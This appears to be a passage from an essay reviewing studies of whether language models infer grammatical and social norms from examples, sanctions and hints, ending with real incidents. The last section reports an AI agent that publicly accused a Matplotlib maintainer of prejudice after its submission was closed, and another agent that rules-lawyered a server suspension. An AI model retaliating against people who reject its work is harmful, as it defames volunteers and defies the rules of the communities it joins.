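The grammar study shows how easily researchers could mistake this kind of recall for inference. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) gave three models sentences from an unnamed language with English translations, then asked about one feature of its grammar, such as whether a number comes before or after its noun. They took the right answers from Grambank, a database in which linguists have recorded the features of 2,467 languages. The main test covered 195 languages and 22 features that the researchers thought a reader could find in ordinary sentences.

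A fieldworker would solve such a problem by matching words with their translations. In Hausa, *watanni uku* means "three months". If *uku* also turns up in sentences about three people or three goats, it probably means "three", so the number follows the noun. This method works only if each sentence is paired with the right translation. Zhang and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched their translations, without telling the models. The accuracy of the two models they tested most thoroughly, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points with up to 128 sentences. Removing the translations made just as little difference.

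The models didn't need the translations, largely because they recognised the languages. From 16 sentence pairs, Qwen3.6 correctly named 59% of the 195 languages, Gemma 4 named 66% and GPT-5.6 Luna named 80%. A model that recognises Estonian can answer using what it learned about Estonian in training. The sentences also helped Gemma 4 with languages it couldn't name, perhaps because it recognised the language family or the region.

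The models' explanations appeared to analyse the text. Depending on the model, 79% to 92% of explanations quoted sentences from it, and the models quoted just as often after the shuffling. Gemma 4 supported a correct answer about Mískito, a language of Central America, by translating "issues" as *niks munia*, words it had taken from an unrelated sentence about recipe ingredients. Qwen3.6 noticed the mismatch in a third of its answers, but its accuracy did not fall.

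Next, the researchers disguised the unknown language with a cipher that replaced vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants. It also changed the accents, because a language such as Polish is easy to recognise from its accents alone. The cipher worked for 127 languages written in the Latin alphabet. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 could name almost none of the disguised languages. Shuffling 128 sentences lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 5.3 points and Qwen3.6's by 6.1.

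This seemed to show that the models could analyse sentences when they had to. But Zhang and colleagues then replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages, and the models' answers shifted towards the grammar of the translation language. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 wrongly judged that the verb comes last in 74% of the languages where it doesn't. Without any translations, it made this mistake for only 15%. For almost every translation language, translations improved accuracy where its grammar agreed with the hidden language's and reduced accuracy where they differed. English agrees with the hidden language on 62% of the questions, so a researcher who used only English could have thought the models were analysing the sentences when they were projecting English grammar onto them.

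Human outsiders can also project a contact language onto the one they are studying, but they can check their guesses with a speaker. The models could not do this because they had only a fixed set of acceptable sentences.

The researchers also ran a test on 24 languages that none of the three models could reliably name. This test used no cipher and covered every feature in Grambank. Always giving the most common answer to each question among the world's languages would have been right 74.8% of the time, and neither Gemma 4 nor Qwen3.6 did better. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, both models did worse after seeing 16 sentences than when they were given only the language's name. Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 41% to 37%, and Qwen3.6's fell from 47% to 36%.

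The test may underestimate what the models could do with better material, because the sentences were written translations and some of the features may never have appeared in them. No linguist took the same test, so it is unclear how much anyone could have inferred from those sentences.

Models have an easier time once a linguist has found the rule. In *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 19,612 examples from published grammars of 18 little-studied languages, removed a word from each and asked models to choose it from four options. The models did better when they also received word-by-word glosses and the grammar's explanation of the point. Using this information is a useful skill, but the linguist who wrote the grammar had already inferred the rule.

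### A group that stops answering

To keep a model from recalling a norm it has read about, researchers can invent one. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, two AI agents know an invented norm and a third, the newcomer, doesn't. The three discuss 50 hard multiple-choice questions, each for three rounds. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the other two share their answers and reasoning with it. If not, they reply "No response."

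The 48 norms are arbitrary. One requires a light-bulb emoji in every message, another sets a 30-word limit, and another requires agents to write "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer has an incentive to learn the norm because it answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. At first it mostly watches the other two talk, and later it mostly takes part.

In the simplest version, the newcomer could look back at its last ten discussions, including the messages that the others had ignored. Even with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, the newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Its instructions were to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if the others were unwilling to engage, with no mention of norms. It could easily have taken the silence as a reason to be friendlier or to explain its answer better. Jean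 Briggs, who knew the Utku far better than this newcomer knew its group, also misread their silence.

Wynn and colleagues then added a step that they call a normative module. Before the newcomer sends a message, a second model edits it to fit the group's norm. They compared four ways of doing this:

- Direct Edit shows the second model past conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with them.
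- Infer + Edit asks it to state the norm in a sentence or two, and then to apply that statement.
- Contrastive asks it to compare messages that the group answered with messages that the group ignored.
- Theory of Mind has it estimate what each agent believes the norm to be, and revise those estimates after every discussion.

All four methods helped. Direct Edit did best, with an average of about 61% of messages following the norm. It never states the norm, much like an insider who can follow a rule without being able to put it into words. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model, reaching 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. When a model states the norm incorrectly, the error carries into every message it edits to match that statement.

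These percentages measure compliance, which depends on more than inference. When a norm required a word to appear an exact number of times, the newcomer complied only 17% of the time, compared with 42% when the norm set a minimum. A model may infer an exact-count norm correctly and still miscount. Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but began them with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was required, although the two rules are equally simple. Other norms are easy to follow by accident. One of the highest rates was for writing at least three paragraphs, which a model might well do without inferring the norm.

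### Copying habits along with the norm

A newcomer also has to distinguish the group's norm from the habits of individual members. To test this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one agent also writes everything in lower case and another uses exclamation marks everywhere.

The newcomer copied the habits too, and versions that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module inferred that every message had to contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the norm required a star, but the module inferred that it required "velmish". Contrastive and Theory of Mind, the two modules that focus most on sanctions, reduced the copying somewhat but did not eliminate it.

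Many of the models copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because Wynn and colleagues counted a message as over-imitation if it copied any of the habits. Suppose one norm and three habits each appear at random in half of a newcomer's messages. The newcomer then follows the norm 50% of the time but copies at least one habit 88% of the time.

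Copying everything can also be sensible when it has no drawback. A guest who doesn't know whether the family cares about folded napkins can safely fold his. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words, telling it about the limit, and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or with alliterative sentences for every letter from A to Z. A newcomer that knew which behaviour mattered would have skipped these habits and followed only the norm.

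Instead, nearly every version became much worse at both following the norm and answering the questions. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following norms, both measures fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. The sonnets also gave the newcomer more text to search for the norm, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the modules' statements about the lightning bolt and the star show the same confusion without any word limit.

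Psychologists use the term over-imitation for a similar habit in children, who often copy an adult's pointless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children do this because they think it is how things are supposed to be done. But children are selective in a way the models were not. In a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and co-workers, preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a material cost.

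The comparison with children is suggestive, but the children were not given the same test as the models. A child in such a study usually watches an adult demonstrate one task, whereas the newcomer model reads long discussions between agents that are not trying to teach it anything. Adults might also struggle to notice some of the norms, such as everyone in a chat using the word "true" exactly twice.

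A newcomer that suspects four features could find the required one with two messages. First it sends a message with only the lightning bolt and the star. If the others answer, neither "side" nor "velmish" is required. It then leaves out the star. If they answer again, the lightning bolt is the required feature. This works because the group sanctions every breach, and at worst both messages go unanswered. Linguists test sentences in much the same way. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should determine whether the group would have sanctioned a message without a particular feature, but none of their four modules plans such experiments.

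### Backing down after a reproach

A newcomer met with silence can tell that something is wrong but not what. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) tested models in simulated group chats where the sanctions were more varied. Each model joined three or four characters who followed a hidden norm and were all played by another model, Gemini 3 Flash. The newcomer could send a message, add an emoji to someone else's, or stay silent. In one type of chat, students discuss their exam results and respond to bad news with dark jokes, so offering sympathy breaks the norm.

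When the newcomer broke a norm, the characters showed disapproval in one of six ways: telling the newcomer directly, hinting at the problem, changing the subject, adding disapproving emojis, ignoring the message, or mockingly imitating it. Jacniacki and Bilski then checked whether the newcomer backed down within three turns, for example by apologising, retracting its message or changing its tone. They call this "repair", although the newcomer is responding to disapproval rather than to a failure to hear or understand.

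Six models each took part in 1,000 chats. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down in 84.3% of the chats in which the group sanctioned it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%. The other four ranged from 71.9% for Gemma 3 27B to 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Models backed down 80.4% of the time after direct reproaches and 61.4% of the time after mocking imitation.

Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as disapproval. But backing down isn't always the best response to mockery. Lee got on better with the Ju/'hoansi when he joked that he was a poor, blind man than when he went looking for a second ox. A model that laughs along may have understood the mockery perfectly, and the scoring could fail to count this. The comparison is also less clear because the characters' sanctions matched the planned type in only 71.6% of the chats where the newcomer broke a norm.

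An apology shows that a model has detected disapproval, but not that it has identified the cause. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also looked at whether models learned from the others' example. For each chat in which the newcomer broke the norm, they counted how often it had seen someone follow the norm before its first breach, then calculated the share of its later actions that were breaches. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more examples were associated with a lower share of breaches, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The other four models showed no clear relationship.

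These correlations are modest, and learning may not explain all of them. If a norm happens to suit a model's usual style, the model will tend to break it only after seeing many examples, and seldom again. But the same could also have happened with the other four models, and their results show no such pattern.

The study's best protection against recall is that each norm has an opposite. For example, some groups expect formal titles where others expect first names, and some want a written reply to a useful link where others want only an emoji. A model that always behaves the same way will therefore break the norm in one of the two groups. Averaged across the models, compliance was 99% when the norm was informal address and only 64% when it was formal address. The 99% is weak evidence of learning, since the models would probably have used first names anyway. They also complied more often with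 norms that called for long answers than with those that called for short ones.

### Noticing a norm only after a hint

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), a follow-up a month later by the same two researchers and a colleague, removed the sanctions. Each model read a group chat of 20 to 34 messages and wrote the next one. Two or three of the earlier messages demonstrated a norm. In one group, for example, people answered yes-or-no questions with a single word. In another, they named a risk before agreeing to any plan, and in a third, nobody apologised when someone pointed out an obvious mistake.

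The researchers wanted norms that models would not follow by default, so they gave Gemini 3 Pro the final message without the demonstrations and discarded any scenario in which it followed the norm anyway. After checking the remaining chats by hand, they had 38 scenarios. Each model answered every scenario three times and passed a scenario if at least two of the replies followed the norm.

They also varied the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The basic prompt asked only for the next message in the chat. Another version added that the conversation might contain "a repeated local pattern or norm", without identifying it.

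| Model | Scenarios passed with the basic prompt | Scenarios passed with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |

Each scenario is worth 2.6 percentage points. With the hint, GPT-5.5 passed one more scenario and Mistral Medium 3.1 passed four fewer, and differences this small could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18 more and Claude Fable 5 passed 13 more, gains much too large to be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also still passed every scenario it had passed without the hint, whereas several other models passed some new scenarios but failed some they had passed before.

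A vaguer instruction to use the earlier conversation to understand the group's tone, relationships and habits didn't help. With it, models passed 32.2% of scenarios on average, compared with 33.2% for the basic prompt. But Winiarek and colleagues found that models could pass almost every scenario if the prompt told them to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses. So at least some models failed mainly because they didn't apply the earlier messages to their own replies.

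Ignoring those messages was not clearly a mistake. Nobody in these chats breaks the pattern and gets a bad reaction, so the transcript shows only a regularity. Two people who answer only "yes" may just be busy. The hint supplies the missing information by making a norm more probable before the model reads any messages. Any Bayesian calculation about the family dinner needs a similar starting assumption.

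The scoring raises another doubt, since Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own. Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. Where they disagreed, the judge was usually too strict. It passed 29 of the 100 replies, while the human checker passed 38. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rejudge all the replies, the overall pattern of results stayed the same, so Gemini's gain is unlikely to come only from bias towards its own replies.

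### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.7 looks considerate in one study, while the closely related Claude Opus 4.8 fails almost two-thirds of the scenarios in another. The two results are compatible because the researchers asked for different things.

| Study | Evidence the model receives | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sentences, usually with translations | The right answer about a feature of grammar | No better than the most common answer on 24 languages that the models didn't recognise |
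| Wynn and colleagues | Other agents' messages, and silence after a breach | A message that follows an arbitrary norm | Rare with memory alone, and 61% on average with the best module |
| Jacniacki and Bilski | A chat, and reactions to the model's own breaches | Backing down within three turns of a sanction | 58–84% |
| Winiarek and colleagues | A chat with two or three examples and no sanctions | A first reply that follows the norm | 21–47% without a hint, and 24–84% with one |

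A model can back down after a complaint without knowing the norm, because apologising is polite in most groups. To pass one of Winiarek and colleagues' scenarios, it has to get its first reply right without any complaint to guide it. The researchers also chose norms that clash with a typical assistant's manners. In one of their groups, the apology that would earn credit in the other study would break the group's norms.

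The choice of model matters too. In Wynn and colleagues' study, the newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and norm-following improved from about 35% to 69% when Gemma 4 31B did the editing instead of GPT-5 Nano. However, a larger model did not fix over-imitation. Zhang and colleagues ran their hardest tests on two mid-sized models, so their findings shouldn't be taken as a limit on what larger models can do.

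Some of the improvement from Wynn and colleagues' modules probably came from their prompts. In the Infer + Edit prompt, they told the model that some agents follow certain criteria and give unhelpful responses to anyone who doesn't. In the Contrastive prompt, they told it to look for things like required symbols and where they appear. These are much stronger hints than the one that helped Claude Fable 5. Nobody has to tell the dinner visitor that an unfamiliar family may have its own rules. If a model looks for local norms only after a hint, its performance will depend on whether the person who set it up thought to give one.

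All the groups are simulated, which makes the tests easier in some ways. Wynn and colleagues' agents refuse to answer after every breach, and Jacniacki and Bilski's characters sanctioned the newcomer in more than 99% of the chats where it broke a norm, whereas the Dutch participants in Molho and colleagues' study usually didn't confront the offender. Each simulated group also has a single norm that every member knows and that applies to everyone.

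In other ways the tests are harder than ordinary life. The chats in Jacniacki and Bilski's study last at most eight turns, whereas the visitor had two weeks of dinners. A newcomer to a real group can also ask a member privately about its norms. None of the four studies gave people the same tests, so nobody knows how well a human outsider would have done.

An AI judge can also share the flaws of the material it scores. In Jacniacki and Bilski's study, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the characters and scored the results. If its representation of mockery is crude, both the characters' behavior and the scores will be crude in the same way. The other two groups of researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing rules with definite answers. A program can check whether a message contains a light bulb, and linguists have already recorded where numbers go in Hausa. But few of the norms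 people care about are so easy to check.

### An agent in a volunteer project

In February 2026 an AI agent broke the norms of a real community, the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. They list small improvements they would like someone to make, and label some of them "Good first issue". Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted code for one of these tasks. The code was clearly written by an AI, and a maintainer named Scott Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice.

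One of the norms the agent broke was a stated rule. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh on the project's policy that new code needs a human "in the loop" who can show that they understand the changes. The volunteers had introduced the policy because they could not easily review all the poor submissions that AI tools were producing.

The label "Good first issue" also carried an unstated expectation that the task would mainly serve to teach a new programmer, with the maintainers' help. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the volunteers choose these tasks to give beginners an easy way into the project and its community. He had spent longer describing this one and measuring its benefits than he would have needed to write the code himself. A newcomer who takes the label to mean "easy work that needs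 doing" will think that working code is all that's needed, and will find the rejection baffling.

A human expert could misread the label in the same way. The agent's more striking breach was publicly attacking the volunteer who had rejected its work. Closing the submission was a mild sanction, and the newcomers in Jacniacki and Bilski's chats usually backed down when sanctioned. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog post instead of reading his account or the original discussion. Like other trouble cases, the dispute got people to say what they thought the rules were, and they did not all agree.

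The case is much weaker evidence of what a model can infer than an experiment would be. The agent may have failed to recognise the norms, or it may have had instructions that led it to ignore them. Shambaugh considered it entirely possible that a human had told it to retaliate. He also thought it could have done so without being told, since its default instructions included "have opinions" and allowed it to rewrite its own personality description. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". He had switched between several models, so it is hard to attribute the behaviour to any one of them.

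A smaller incident in September shows an agent relying on the written rules alone. jaz (2026), who helps run the Welsh social media server Toot Wales, reported that an AI agent had tried to create an account there and appealed against its suspension. The agent listed the activities the server's policy prohibited, such as copying posts from elsewhere and adding hashtags automatically, and pointed out that it had done none of them. It also emailed the server's help line. jaz complained of being "rules-lawyered".

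The short post by jaz doesn't give the reason for the suspension, and the agent may have been right about the wording. A guest who started eating before the grandmother could also truthfully say that nobody had told him not to. But people who write such a list rarely try to include everything they would object to. They expect newcomers to understand its purpose and apply it to cases nobody thought of.
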